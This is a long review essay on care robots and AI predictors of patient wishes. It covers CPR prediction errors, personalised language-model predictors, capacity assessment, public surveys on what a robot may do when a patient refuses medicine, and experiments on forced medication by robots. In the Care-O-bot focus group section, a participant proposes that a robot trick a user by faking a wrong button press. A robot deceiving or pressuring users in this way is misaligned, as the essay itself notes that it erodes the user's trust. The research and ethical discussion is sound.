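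The answers themselves may also not reflect a considered choice. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier and Vilpert's group reported that only 9.3% of respondents correctly judged a 70-year-old's chance of surviving to discharge after CPR outside a hospital. Those who did were about 18 percentage points more likely to refuse CPR. A model trained on such answers predicts what people say when most of them misjudge the odds. In the Dutch model's terms, the predicted choice scores low on information, even if the prediction is accurate.

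### One thousand patients

Two predictors that are both 70% accurate can make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 patients suffer cardiac arrest, and 650 of them would want CPR and 350 would not. A predictor that is right 70% of the time makes 300 mistakes, which could all involve patients who would want CPR, all involve patients who would not, or be split between the two groups.

| Predictor | CPR against the patient's wishes | No CPR although the patient wanted it | Total mistakes |
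|---|---|---|---|
| Right about 70% of each group | 105 | 195 | 300 |
| Right about 90% of those who want CPR and 33% of those who don't | 235 | 65 | 300 |
| Always predicts that the patient wants CPR | 350 | 0 | 350 |

The first predictor gives "no CPR" for 440 patients and is wrong for 195 of them (44%). Hospitals usually attempt CPR unless the patient has refused it in advance. Following the predictor instead would spare 245 people a resuscitation they did not want, but withhold CPR from 195 who wanted it. Few people would accept that exchange, even though the predictor makes fewer mistakes in total.

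A predictor usually produces a probability, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts on it. Moving this threshold turns the first row of the table into something like the second. The choice of threshold depends on how much worse it is to let a patient die who wanted to live than to revive one who did not, which is an ethical question. Researchers who report only overall accuracy do not answer it.

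### A model of one person

Earp and colleagues propose predicting a patient's choices with a language model. They would take a model already trained on a vast amount of general text and train it further, or "fine-tune" it, on material by or about the patient. This could include emails, blog posts, health records and recorded conversations with doctors. While still competent, the patient could also answer questionnaires or make a series of choices between imaginary treatments. Relatives could fill gaps later. Engineers could give the most relevant material more influence by training the model on it more times.

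The model should predict which treatment the patient would want, how she would want others to decide for her, and how certain she would be about both. Earp and colleagues give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A predictor based on population data might estimate that most young women like her would refuse further tube feeding, but her own writing might show that she would want it to continue.

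Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in a reply to their critics, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, that nobody had completed and formally tested a detailed prototype of this system by April 2026, though they are working on one. They regard Starke and colleagues' results as encouraging, but those models learned from survey answers rather than from emails.

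The closest tests with a language model have used synthetic patients. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues generated 50 synthetic patients from real choices by people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, cost and later limits on health. Given 28 of these choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample choices to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

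The same researchers tested GPT-4 on offers of donor kidneys in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, a conference abstract from May 2026. Each of 605 synthetic patients made six choices between two kidneys. GPT-4 predicted a patient's choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five, so most of its accuracy did not depend on knowing much about the individual.

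Synthetic patients are probably easier to predict than real ones. In the kidney test, a statistical model fitted to the original patients generated every choice, so the choices followed a regular pattern with some random variation. A real patient may misread a question or care about something the researchers left out. However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

Evidence from real people gives less support to the idea that a language model can learn someone's preferences from examples alone. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared models with people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Giving the models 20 of a person's earlier choices did little or nothing to systematically improve their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network trained on the same 20 examples got about 82% right when people had to choose, and 76% when the task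 allowed for indecision. The examples contained enough information, but the language models did not use it well. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise argues that describing a person to a language model in more detail does not make its answers faithful to that individual.

These results weaken the assumption that more personal detail automatically produces a more personal prediction. They do not refute the proposal by Earp and colleagues, because it would train the model on a person's material instead of placing examples in its instructions, and because the kidney choices were about other people's treatment. Georg Starke and Ralf Jox have raised a related worry, that even a fine-tuned model may reproduce the most common views in its original training text instead of the person's own. Earp and colleagues answer that engineers can adjust how strongly the personal material counts, and that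 only tests can show whether this is enough.

The personal material may also be an unreliable guide to what a patient wants. People post on social media to make an impression, and they may do the same when they tell a doctor about their values. Medical records can be wrong too. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated wishes agreed with the orders in their records in only 30.2% of cases. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* reports that about 30% of patients change their preferences in unpredictable ways, which limits what anyone can infer from an email written ten years ago.

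Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, goes further and argues that a personalised predictor has no good use. If the patient's files contain relevant evidence, people can read it directly and in context. If the files contain none, the model will produce a plausible answer that at best reflects what similar people want. An example in Earp and colleagues' reply partly supports her. They imagine a predictor that explains its answer by citing a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. Once his family has read the email, the prediction adds little.

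But somebody has to find the email first, and a language model can search thirty years of correspondence in minutes, far faster than a frightened family could. There may also be cases between Marchegiani's two, where no single message settles the matter but many small remarks suggest the same choice. Nobody has yet shown with real patients that a model can combine such remarks better than a spouse can. A test planned at Harborview hospital was still at the conceptual stage when *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live* described it. The eventual target was for the model to be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as surrogates already are.

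### Capacity, understanding and reflection

A care robot usually needs to assess whether a patient can make a decision, rather than predict what she would choose. A woman who declines her blood pressure tablet has said what she wants, but the robot still needs to determine whether she understands what she is refusing and can weigh the consequences.

A judgement about capacity is harder to check than a predicted choice, because researchers can compare a prediction with the patient's own answer but usually have only another person's judgement to compare a capacity judgement with. A program that always agreed with experienced clinicians would have learned their mistakes too, just as METHAD learned to imitate ethics committees. If Buchanan and Brock are right that setting the threshold is part of the ethical analysis, two clinicians can both understand a patient's answers correctly and still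 reach different conclusions.

A robot could observe some parts of capacity more easily than others. It could ask the woman to explain in her own words what the tablet does, compare her reply with the facts, and ask again ten minutes later to see whether she has retained the information. Weighing and reflection are harder to observe. A patient may say "I don't want it" after years of thought about a long illness, or without any thought at all. A robot that judged reflection by how fully people explain themselves would underrate patients who are tired, hard of hearing or speaking a second language.

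How often a robot wrongly flags people as unable to decide also depends on how common incapacity is. Suppose a robot judges capacity correctly 90% of the time, which is an invented and perhaps generous figure. Among 1,000 hospital patients, of whom 300 lack capacity, it would flag 340 as unable to decide, and 70 of these (21%) would in fact be able to. In private homes, if only 50 people in 1,000 were unable to make the decision in question, it would flag 140, and 95 of them (68%) would be able to decide. It would miss only five who could not. The robot would therefore be wrong about most of the people it proposed to overrule at home, where a nurse is least likely to be nearby to correct it.

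When most patients can make their own decisions, even a good test for incapacity can wrongly flag more patients than it correctly flags. This gives the presumption of capacity in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* a statistical justification as well as a moral one. A sensible response to a flag is to explain the choice more clearly or call someone who can assess the patient properly, since either is far better for a capable patient than being overruled.

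The 2014 Dutch paper does not define mental integrity, so researchers would have to agree on what counts as losing it before they could test a robot's estimate of that loss. They might compare how pressured patients feel after one reminder and after five, but patients can also lose mental integrity through influence they never notice.

### Why a correct prediction is not a decision

Some philosophers would object to relying on a predictor even if these problems were solved and it was nearly always right. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that the right choice is the one the patient would have made. A predictor can only help with the factual question.

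Critics of preference predictors, including Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, argue that respecting a patient's autonomy takes more than reaching the decision she would have made. On a strong version of this view, the people who decide for her should use only the reasons and evidence that she would have used. The fact that most women her age refuse a treatment is not one of her reasons for refusing it. Jakob Mainz adds that patients may have wishes about how their choices are predicted. A woman might want her family to follow her wishes but not want them to learn those wishes from an algorithm that has read her messages.

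Earp and colleagues reply that surrogates face the same problem. A daughter may correctly report that her father would not want treatment if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, without knowing why. Few people would say she had failed to respect him. Earp and colleagues add that a personalised predictor at least draws on the patient's own words, and that patients who dislike the method could decline it in advance.

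The reply succeeds against the demand for reasons, since it would be unfair to require a machine to understand a patient better than her family must. But the patient or the law has appointed the surrogates, and others can ask them to justify their choices. A machine doesn't gain either of these features by being more accurate. Accuracy matters a great deal to patients, and Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often do not know a patient's wishes. For that minority, who decides matters more than accuracy.

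A model trained on the Dutch addict's diary might predict very accurately that he would want his carers to force treatment on him in a crisis. His signed declaration might express the same wish, but only the declaration can give a judge grounds to authorise treatment, because it is his own decision rather than a prediction.

Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style have suggested a use for the personalised predictor that largely avoids this objection, as Earp and colleagues report in their 2026 reply. The model would draft an advance directive while the patient still has capacity, and she would correct and approve it. Its errors would matter less because she could remove them, and the final directive would be her own decision. A model could draft a care robot's protocol in the same way, and the patient could go through it line by line.

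If a predictor is instead used after the patient has lost capacity, it may gain more authority than anyone intended. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that an accurate predictor might leave surrogates and clinicians morally or even legally obliged to follow it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, of whom 21 supported the idea but thought that surrogates should decide how to use the predictions. The other five would not use them because they chose what they thought was best for the patient. Some surrogates also worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions might be biased against minority groups.

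### Patients who are refusing now

All of this applies only to patients who cannot speak for themselves. When an adult with capacity refuses something, her refusal is the decision, so no prediction is needed. Suppose a robot's model gives a 90% chance that the woman wants her tablet, and she says no. The robot should not treat her refusal as more evidence to combine with the 90%. Doing so would give the least protection to people whose choices surprise the model, including anyone who has just changed her mind.

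The prediction could still help the robot decide what to say. If she has taken the tablet every morning for a year and then refuses it, the robot has reason to ask whether something is wrong. She might say that the tablet has started to make her dizzy, and the robot could tell her nurse if she agrees. If the prediction were wrong, the robot would only have asked her one unnecessary question.

Patients who lack capacity but still express a wish are the hardest group. A man with dementia may have written years ago that he wanted every treatment, but now push the spoon away each time the robot offers his medicine. A model trained on his old letters would predict the earlier wish. Earp and colleagues say that people should also ask about such a patient's present attitudes, which may deserve consideration in their own right. English law counts both his past and present wishes without ranking them,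 so even knowing exactly what he once wanted would not settle the decision.

Most of the available evidence also concerns choices that care robots rarely face. More than 90% of the scenarios in the 2006 review involved treatment to save or sustain life, so they cannot show how well a relative or a machine would predict whether a man wants to wash before breakfast. A family that guesses wrong about CPR may never know, but everyday choices recur, so a robot that helps him every morning can ask him hundreds of times a year and find out at once when it has guessed wrong.

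## What the public would let a robot do to a patient who refuses

A robot needs limits on what it may do when a patient refuses, even if it predicts her wishes well. The limits for MedEthEx and METHAD came from ethicists' verdicts, but another approach is to ask the public. In a survey published in 2020, researchers played the part of a company developing a care robot and asked Americans how it should treat Annie, a patient who refuses her medicine. Other researchers have since run experiments on whether people would accept more from a human nurse than from a robot.

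### Annie and twelve things a robot might do

The researchers drew up two lists of six actions that robots could already carry out or might plausibly manage soon. The autonomy list included repeating the request, taking away Annie's entertainment, limiting her freedom of movement and physically restraining her. The privacy list included recording her decision, telling a person she trusts and telling her doctor. Each list also had an option to leave her alone.

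Respondents first ranked the six actions in each list by how badly each would violate Annie's autonomy or privacy. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if everybody gives the same order and 0 if all the actions have the same average rank. W was 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy. With this many respondents, W is almost equal to the average correlation between two people's rankings, so two randomly chosen respondents would tend to agree fairly well about what restricts Annie's autonomy but much less about what invades her privacy.

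Respondents then read eight versions of Annie's story. In each, she would develop a different non-fatal condition if she did not take the medicine, and a short description in everyday language explained what living with it was like. The conditions included mild vision impairment, severe neck pain, severe Parkinson's disease and acute schizophrenia. Their disability weights, taken from earlier European surveys, ranged from 0.003 to 0.778 on a scale from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). For each version, respondents selected every action they considered permissible.

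The researchers kept responses from 223 of the 304 people who completed the survey on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. They excluded people who failed a check question, seemed to be outside the United States or shared an internet address with another respondent. The median age was 34, the oldest respondent was 67, and few worked in health care.

Respondents would let the robot do more when the condition was more serious, and they accepted violations of privacy more readily than violations of autonomy. More than 75% of them gave the same answer in about half of the 96 combinations of twelve actions and eight conditions. The researchers checked whether the remaining disagreement arose because people differed about how invasive each action was, but taking each person's own ranking into account did not improve agreement. Two people could both consider telling the doctor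 a mild intrusion and still disagree about whether the robot may do it.

### Five rules and what they leave open

The researchers drew five rules from the answers:

1. Always repeat the request to take the medicine.
2. Never restrain the patient.
3. Always take some action if the patient would otherwise develop acute schizophrenia.
4. If the condition is severe, record the refusal and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
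5. Never constrain the patient's autonomy if the condition is less severe.

The fourth rule is based on answers about the three most severe conditions and the fifth on answers about the four mildest, so neither covers the one condition in between. Respondents disagreed about whether the robot could violate privacy even slightly when the condition was mild. For the most severe conditions, they disagreed about the most invasive privacy violations and about which autonomy violations were acceptable.

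The public's view on the first rule differs from Pontier and Hoorn's program, which treats asking again as a loss of autonomy. But nobody asked the respondents how often the robot could repeat its request. For a mild condition, the five rules clearly support only repeating the request, so a robot that followed them literally would never stop asking a patient to take a vitamin pill. Annie also gives no reason for refusing in the story. Respondents might have answered differently if she had said that the medicine made her dizzy and she would rather accept the risk of going without it.

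Most respondents can also accept each action separately without accepting all of them together. Suppose that 75% would let the robot record the refusal, 75% would let it tell the doctor and 75% would let it tell a trusted person. If no one objected to more than one action, only 25% would accept all three. A robot that did everything the fourth rule allows could then be acting against the wishes of most respondents.

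In the story, Annie is certain to develop the condition, whereas most medicines only change the odds. Suppose a stroke has a disability weight of 0.5, and a blood pressure tablet lowers a woman's chance of having one this year from 3% to 2%. (These numbers are invented.) Her expected loss from refusing is 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005, which is close to the mildest condition in the survey. A robot that considered only how bad a stroke is would report her to her doctor under the fourth rule, but the survey found no agreement that a robot may report a patient over an expected loss this small.

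It is also unclear why respondents tolerated more interference when the condition was severe. The three most severe conditions were acute schizophrenia, severe depression and severe Parkinson's disease. Respondents may have thought the greater harm justified it, or assumed that somebody at risk of schizophrenia could not decide for herself. That assumption would be a poor basis for a rule, since a diagnosis alone does not show that a person lacks capacity.

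### A nurse ordered to use force

Annie's respondents rejected restraint for every condition. *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues, 2023) examined whether people object more to force when a robot uses it. The research began with interviews in nine Finnish care homes, where an anthropologist read 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient.

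Most residents reacted with aversion or fear, mainly because the patient had lost control, and many forgot that the nurse was a robot. When the anthropologist asked them to imagine a human nurse instead, some found that worse, because a person would be aware of what she was doing. Many others found it less frightening, because a human nurse could ask the doctor for the reasons and explain them to the patient. One 91-year-old woman said she would not know whether the doctor had really given the robot the order.

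The four experiments used a similar story, set in 2035. A chief physician tells Lena, who is either an experienced nurse or a robot, that a patient in compulsory treatment must take a medicine. Lena knows that the patient does not absolutely need it. She either forces the patient to take it or defies the order. Participants rated her conduct from 1 to 7 on ten items, such as whether it was morally right. Laakasuo and colleagues report 2,150 participants in total, although the four samples they report add up to 1,884 after exclusions.

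The last column of the table shows how much lower the robot scored than the human nurse when both used force.

| Setting | Participants | What else varied | Robot's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 |
| Online | 981 | Nurse is competent / makes constant mistakes | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| Library in Helsinki | 268 | Patient is unchanged / dies the next day | 0.56 / 0.70 |
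| Online | 500 | Chief physician is a human or an AI | 1.44 |

The figure of 1.44 is probably the sum of two gaps, one for each kind of physician. Half of it, 0.72, would fit both the test statistic the researchers report and the results of the other experiments. If so, using force lowered the robot's score by about half a point to one point more than it lowered the human nurse's. When Lena respected the refusal, the human and the robot generally scored about the same.

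None of the added details removed this gap. Participants rated competent nurses more highly, whether human or robot, but still objected more to the robot's use of force. They gave every nurse lower ratings if the patient died, even though the story did not link the death to anything Lena had done. They did not judge force by a robot more harshly when an AI replaced the chief physician, but they gave especially high ratings to a robot that defied an AI physician.

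Participants preferred a competent human nurse to defy the order, but they rated an error-prone one 0.35 points higher if she obeyed it and used force. This makes some sense, because a nurse who often makes mistakes may also be wrong that the patient can do without the medicine. Participants did not prefer obedience from an error-prone robot.

The medicine in the story is not essential, so the results do not show what people would want if refusing it could kill the patient. The story also says that the human Lena "decides" what to do, while the robot "calculates" what is better, which may have made the robot seem colder. But the robot also calculates when it respects the refusal, and participants did not usually rate it lower for that, so the word alone cannot explain the gap.

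People also hold the robot less responsible, although they approve of its conduct less. *Can robots have morals?*, the University of Helsinki's summary of the research, reports that when the patient died, participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot. In the care homes, two thirds of the residents blamed the supervising doctor or the programmer for what the robot did, and many were sure that the robot was not responsible. This may be partly why people object to a robot using force, since a patient cannot hold it to account as she could a nurse, by demanding an explanation and complaining to the hospital.

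### A nurse who insists without using force

Another group of researchers changed the story so that nobody uses force. In their experiment, published in 2023, 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, read about a woman with a physical illness but no cognitive problems. She refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. A human or robot nurse tells her either what she would gain by taking it or what she would lose by refusing. The nurse then either respects her decision or says she will have to take the medicine.

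Participants again preferred the nurse who respected the refusal, but this time they judged the human and robot nurses similarly. The table shows their average ratings on a scale of 1 to 7, with both kinds of nurse combined.

| Rating | Respects the refusal | Insists on the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Moral acceptability | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warmth | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competence | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.11 | 5.37 |

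A nurse who respected the refusal seemed much warmer than one who insisted, but slightly less competent and trustworthy. The difference in trustworthiness appeared only when the nurse had described the medicine's benefits. In that case, a nurse who insisted scored 5.54 for trustworthiness and one who gave way scored 5.01. Perhaps giving way made the nurse sound less sure of her advice.

These results could mislead a company that tested its robot by asking customers how competent it seemed. The company would find a small advantage in a robot that insists, although the same customers would consider its behaviour less acceptable. The participants were also judging a nurse who was looking after somebody else. A patient who has just been told she must take something unpleasant might judge the nurse's trustworthiness differently.

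The robot may have avoided extra disapproval because it did not use force. But the stories differ in other ways. In this one, both nurses explain themselves, which many of the Finnish residents thought a robot could not do, and both follow instructions from an AI system. We would need an experiment that changed only the use of force to know whether force makes the difference.

Here too, participants held the human nurse more responsible than the robot (4.44 against 3.30), whichever decision the nurse made. People therefore seem to assign less responsibility to a robot even when they find its conduct just as acceptable.

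### Whether people judge robots and humans by the same standards

Developers often assume that a robot may do whatever a good human carer may do. If they are right, they could take a robot's rules from nursing codes instead of running a new survey for every machine. Six studies in the United States and Germany, published in 2023, tested this assumption and found little evidence against it. The researchers concluded that developers can model rules for robots on the norms between people. That is a strong conclusion to draw from not finding a difference, because a study needs many participants to rule out a gap of half a point.

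*Humans and robots are nearly ethically equivalent* (2024), a partial replication, reports two more online experiments and a new analysis of older data. Participants tended to rate a robot's actions as slightly less ethical than a human's, though the difference varied by scenario. The paper still recommends deriving rules for robots from those for humans. This seems reasonable as a starting point, although a small average difference can hide a larger one for particular acts, such as forced medication.

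*Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 5,837 people. Most were about a doctor who decides whether to switch off the life support of a man in a coma. English-speaking participants approved of switching it off 0.76 points less if the doctor was a robot, and Czech participants 0.52 points less. But when the doctor kept the life support on, participants judged the human and the robot about equally.

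Participants in these two experiments generally preferred switching off the life support, so the robot doctor lost approval for the more popular choice, while the robot nurse had lost approval for the less popular one. The idea that people simply punish robots for making the wrong decision cannot explain both results. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that no existing theory predicts when people will judge a robot more harshly. Perhaps people object when a robot does something serious to a patient who has not asked for it.

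One experiment gives only weak support to the idea that a patient's request makes a robot's decision acceptable. In it, a conscious, terminally ill patient feels that he is suffocating and repeatedly asks to die. When the doctor took him off the respirator, a robot doctor scored only 0.29 points lower than a human doctor, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the robot scored significantly lower in the three other versions, including one in which the doctor gave him a lethal drug, even though the patient made the same request. The gap also did not vary reliably across the four versions.

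When the story described both doctors as highly competent, the robot's disadvantage for switching off life support was only 0.15 points and no longer significant. But in the forced-medication experiment, a competent robot remained at a clear disadvantage. Developers could perhaps overcome some of people's doubts about a robot's medical decisions by showing that it makes them well, but on the present evidence, that would not make people accept force from a robot as they do from a nurse.

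### What a majority can settle

The paper on the Annie survey defends its method partly by criticizing the alternatives. It argues that philosophical theories tend to yield rules that are vague, inconsistent or too hard to compute. Machine learning can pick up biases from its data, and its reasoning is often opaque. Survey questions can cover one robot in one situation, so the answers are easy to turn into instructions. Users and developers can read, discuss and change the resulting rules. The paper also considers such rules legitimate because human norms arise in much the same way, as a group settles on trade-offs that most of its members accept.

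This is a good argument against letting engineers decide when a robot should tell a doctor about a missed dose. A company that makes this decision privately has less claim to represent patients' views than a well-run survey does. Surveys are also cheap enough to repeat when the robot or its setting changes.

The Annie survey was only a trial of the method, however. The researchers want to use the method to consult patients, families, caregivers and health professionals, but their respondents were mostly young or middle-aged Americans who did not work in health care. The researchers did not ask whether any of them needed care.

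People who need care may answer differently. Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues (2023), in *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots*, asked 1,273 Americans to imagine living in a nursing home. In one scene a carer helps them wash, and in the other a carer brings a glass of water and nudges them to drink. About half read about a human carer and the rest about a robot. On a scale from 0 to 6, average comfort was 4.39 with the human and 3.71 with the robot.

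Among the 114 participants who said they needed nursing care, comfort with the two carers did not differ significantly. For everyone else, the robot lowered comfort by 0.63 points in the washing scene and 0.89 in the scene with the water. The group needing care was small, with 57 people reading about each kind of carer. It was also 74% male, compared with 40% of the whole sample, so it may not be typical of people in nursing homes. Still, the result suggests that a general survey could overstate how much patients dislike robots.

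Being comfortable with a robot that helps you wash does not mean you would accept one that ignores your refusal. In the Finnish interviews, the residents who needed the most care objected a little less to forced medication, and a few of them supposed they "would get used to anything", which sounds more like resignation than consent. A questionnaire would record this as a higher score, whereas in a conversation an older person could explain it.

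Even if every respondent were a patient, the right to refuse treatment could not depend on the respondents' approval, because it protects people whose choices others consider wrong. If 90% of patients agreed that a robot may lock the door until Annie takes her medicine, her refusal would still count just as much, provided she has the capacity to decide. In the Brazilian and Portuguese experiment, the nurse who told a mentally capable woman that she would have to take her medicine scored 4.54 for moral acceptability, above the middle of the scale. A developer who treated this score as permission would build a robot that pressures patients who are entitled to refuse.

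A majority can more easily justify limits on a robot than powers over a patient. A capable patient who refuses her medicine loses nothing if the public forbids robots to restrain anyone. But if the public allows a robot to report her to her doctor, people who have never met her have given away some of her privacy. Limits can also do harm, for instance if a robot may not stop a confused man from walking into traffic. But a nurse or relative could still stop him and, unlike the robot, would be answerable for doing so.

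Surveys could also supply a robot's default settings, such as how many times it asks and whom it tells. Each patient could change these settings while she is able to, as Hooker and Kim's proposal about consent would allow. The majority's view would apply only to patients who had not expressed their own.

The defaults would be hardest to set for severe conditions, where the Annie survey found little agreement about restricting a patient's autonomy. The researchers suggest asking more detailed questions, and they expect people to agree more about a real robot in a particular setting than about an imaginary one. They note that more than half of respondents in a survey of 27 European countries wanted to ban robots from providing care, whereas people who have used such robots are generally positive about them. More detail would help if respondents disagree because they picture different robots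 or patients, but not if they picture the same case and disagree about how much a patient's refusal should count when her health is at serious risk.

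## What users want: the Care-O-bot focus groups and meal-assistance robots

Respondents in the Annie survey could only choose from a fixed list of actions. The European project ACCOMPANY, which developed a home robot for older people, let potential users discuss such cases at length. Its researchers held 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK: 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 38 paid carers. The project used Care-O-bot 3, a mobile robot with an arm, meant for people who need some help at home but have no significant cognitive impairment.

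The groups discussed four invented users:

- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that heal better if she moves around. The robot keeps suggesting a walk to the window. She ignores it and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, loves talking about fishing with his one old friend. His daughter wants the robot to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he says he is too old to make new friends.
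- Nina, 70, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since a stroke. Her robot won't help her until she says please.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot. After a fall that left him on the floor for several hours, his daughters-in-law want the robot to alert them whenever he falls. They also want to block the poker site. He objects to both.

The researchers wrote these stories to bring values such as autonomy and safety into conflict, so the fact that the groups talked about those values proves little. Their attempts to settle the conflicts are more informative.

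### Reminding, persuading and tricking

Draper, Sorell and colleagues report in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding* that the older participants gave great weight to each user's wishes, as long as the user was of sound mind. "If they say no it should be no, shouldn't it?" asked one French participant.

The focus group participants generally welcomed reminders, especially about medicine, but were divided about robots that try to change a person's character. Several objected to Nina's robot, and one compared it to making a three-year-old say please. The Dutch groups were more willing to have it teach her manners. Draper and colleagues suggest that people accept reminders because they help a person carry out her own plans. That reason no longer applies once she has changed her mind, for example by deciding not to take a tablet.

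Many participants would put some pressure on Frank. They suggested adding the forum to his robot and letting him find it, or having him try it a few times and then removing it if he still disliked it. One suggested showing him the forum while pretending to have pressed the wrong button, because "sometimes you have to use fair means and foul". Frank could still decline, but this plan works only if he doesn't know the mistake is deliberate. It is also riskier for a robot than for a daughter, because if Frank discovers that his robot fakes mistakes, he has reason to doubt what it tells him about his medicine.

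Some participants distinguished encouraging a person from preventing him from doing what he wants. Louis's daughters-in-law had taken away his walking sticks to make him use a safer walking frame, and one Dutch participant accepted this because he could still walk. This distinction differs from the one between soft and hard paternalism, which depends on whether the person's choice is voluntary. It is easier to program because the robot has to track only which options remain open, not what Louis understands. But it misses pressure that leaves every option open, such as a request repeated every ten minutes. The groups thought that a robot, which never tires, must at some point stop asking, but like the respondents to the Annie survey, they did not settle on how many times it should ask.

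Draper and colleagues also criticise a strategy within their own project. When a user refused an activity, the robot or a carer would offer to do it with her, as if she were a child who wanted company. They argue that an adult's refusal should normally count as her considered preference. Marie stays in her chair because she is afraid of falling and because walking is uncomfortable. Offering to walk beside her addresses her fear but not her discomfort, so the robot should ask why she is refusing before it decides how to respond.

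### Falls and poker

The older participants were most willing to overrule Louis about his falls. They thought he should have a chance to get up by himself, but they were uncomfortable letting him program the robot never to call for help. Nobody established how long the robot should wait before calling, though one paid carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot.

A delay of that kind could remove most of the conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Louis falls 50 times a year and gets up within ten minutes 46 times. A robot that reports every fall would send 50 messages, 46 of them about falls he could handle. With a ten-minute delay, it would send four. He might wait ten minutes longer for help after a serious fall, but he wouldn't be left waiting for hours. Ten minutes could be too long after a head injury, so the robot should also ask whether he is hurt and call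 at once if he doesn't answer.

Overruling a competent man still needs a justification. The best one resembles Mill's bridge example. A man who refused alerts last month may not have imagined lying on a cold floor, unable to reach the toilet, and a call lets somebody find out what he wants now. That justification doesn't apply if he is fully alert and again tells the robot to call nobody. Most participants would probably still want the robot to call if he was in serious danger, but their agreement doesn't explain why his refusal should count for less than a refusal of medicine.

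Opinions about the poker were more mixed. Many said Louis could spend his money as he liked, while others wanted to limit his stakes or his access to the site. One British participant compared the robot to a visiting nurse who suggests a game of poker. A health service could reasonably leave gambling off a robot it pays for, since Louis could play on another device. His relatives would need a stronger reason to block a site he already uses.

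### A robot with conditions attached

Some older participants thought that because Marie had agreed to the robot in order to get better, she had an obligation to make an effort to walk with it. Draper and colleagues agree that expecting people to keep their side of a bargain can be consistent with respect for autonomy. But patients can withdraw their consent to care, so neither the robot nor anybody else may compel Marie to walk. Her agreement is therefore weaker than a Dutch self-binding declaration, which can lead to compulsory treatment.

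However, the provider may take the robot away. Draper and colleagues argue that this is not coercion if the goals were reasonable and Marie understood them in advance. They compare the arrangement to accepting a car on the condition of giving the neighbours lifts.

The comparison works best for somebody who can manage without the car. Marie's robot also fetches her drinks and reminds her to take her antibiotics. If refusing to walk means losing all of that help, the threat may put more pressure on her than reminders would. Her alternatives also matter. One British participant assumed that nobody had told Marie to choose between the robot and a care home. An informal carer in another group wanted users to sign an agreement to have the robot instead of going into a care home. A user who signed and then refused to cooperate could lose her home, so the agreement would hardly meet Hooker and Kim's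 condition that she had realistic alternatives.

Draper and colleagues note that a robot with many functions is hard to give up, and suggest that several simpler devices would give people more choice. A provider could get much the same result with one robot by ending the walking programme and leaving the reminders in place. Draper and colleagues also point out that a provider who planned to remove the robot once Marie had recovered would give her a reason to recover slowly. The project's researchers later proposed a trial period, a right to veto who receives the robot's data, and a conversation about removing the robot if the user often fails to cooperate.

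### Therapy appointments in a Swiss nursing home

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot that would find nursing home residents, remind them of therapy appointments and walk with them to the therapy room. They consulted five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In the interviews, participants chose the three most important of 14 values for each of the robot's tasks and explained their choices.

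All the groups agreed that a resident may refuse therapy. In one relative's words, the robot "should motivate but not decide". Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident before accepting a refusal. Therapists in the home already try at least twice, but one doubted that a robot could recognise when a second attempt was worthwhile.

Participants disagreed more about how residents should return to their rooms. Some residents wanted to go alone, but a caregiver said that some residents cannot judge the danger and that safety comes first. Autonomy ranked above care when a resident declined therapy, but this caregiver ranked it below safety when a resident might fall or get lost. The two rankings are compatible if the second applies only to residents who lack the capacity to decide whether to go alone. A robot that applied it to everyone would restrict people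 who know the risk and accept it.

Zhong and Schmiedel suggest that the robot should negotiate, accept the resident's decision and then notify the staff, who can intervene if necessary. This leaves a person to judge the resident's capacity, and in a nursing home somebody is usually close enough to do so. But the resident loses some privacy when the robot notifies staff. Zhong and Schmiedel want the robot to ask for consent before it tells staff that a resident feels unwell, but they don't require consent for reporting a refusal.

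Participants mentioned autonomy less often than safety, but a designer shouldn't weight the two values by how often they were mentioned. Autonomy came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, whereas safety mattered throughout. Weighting by mentions would give a refusal less protection simply because refusals are rare.

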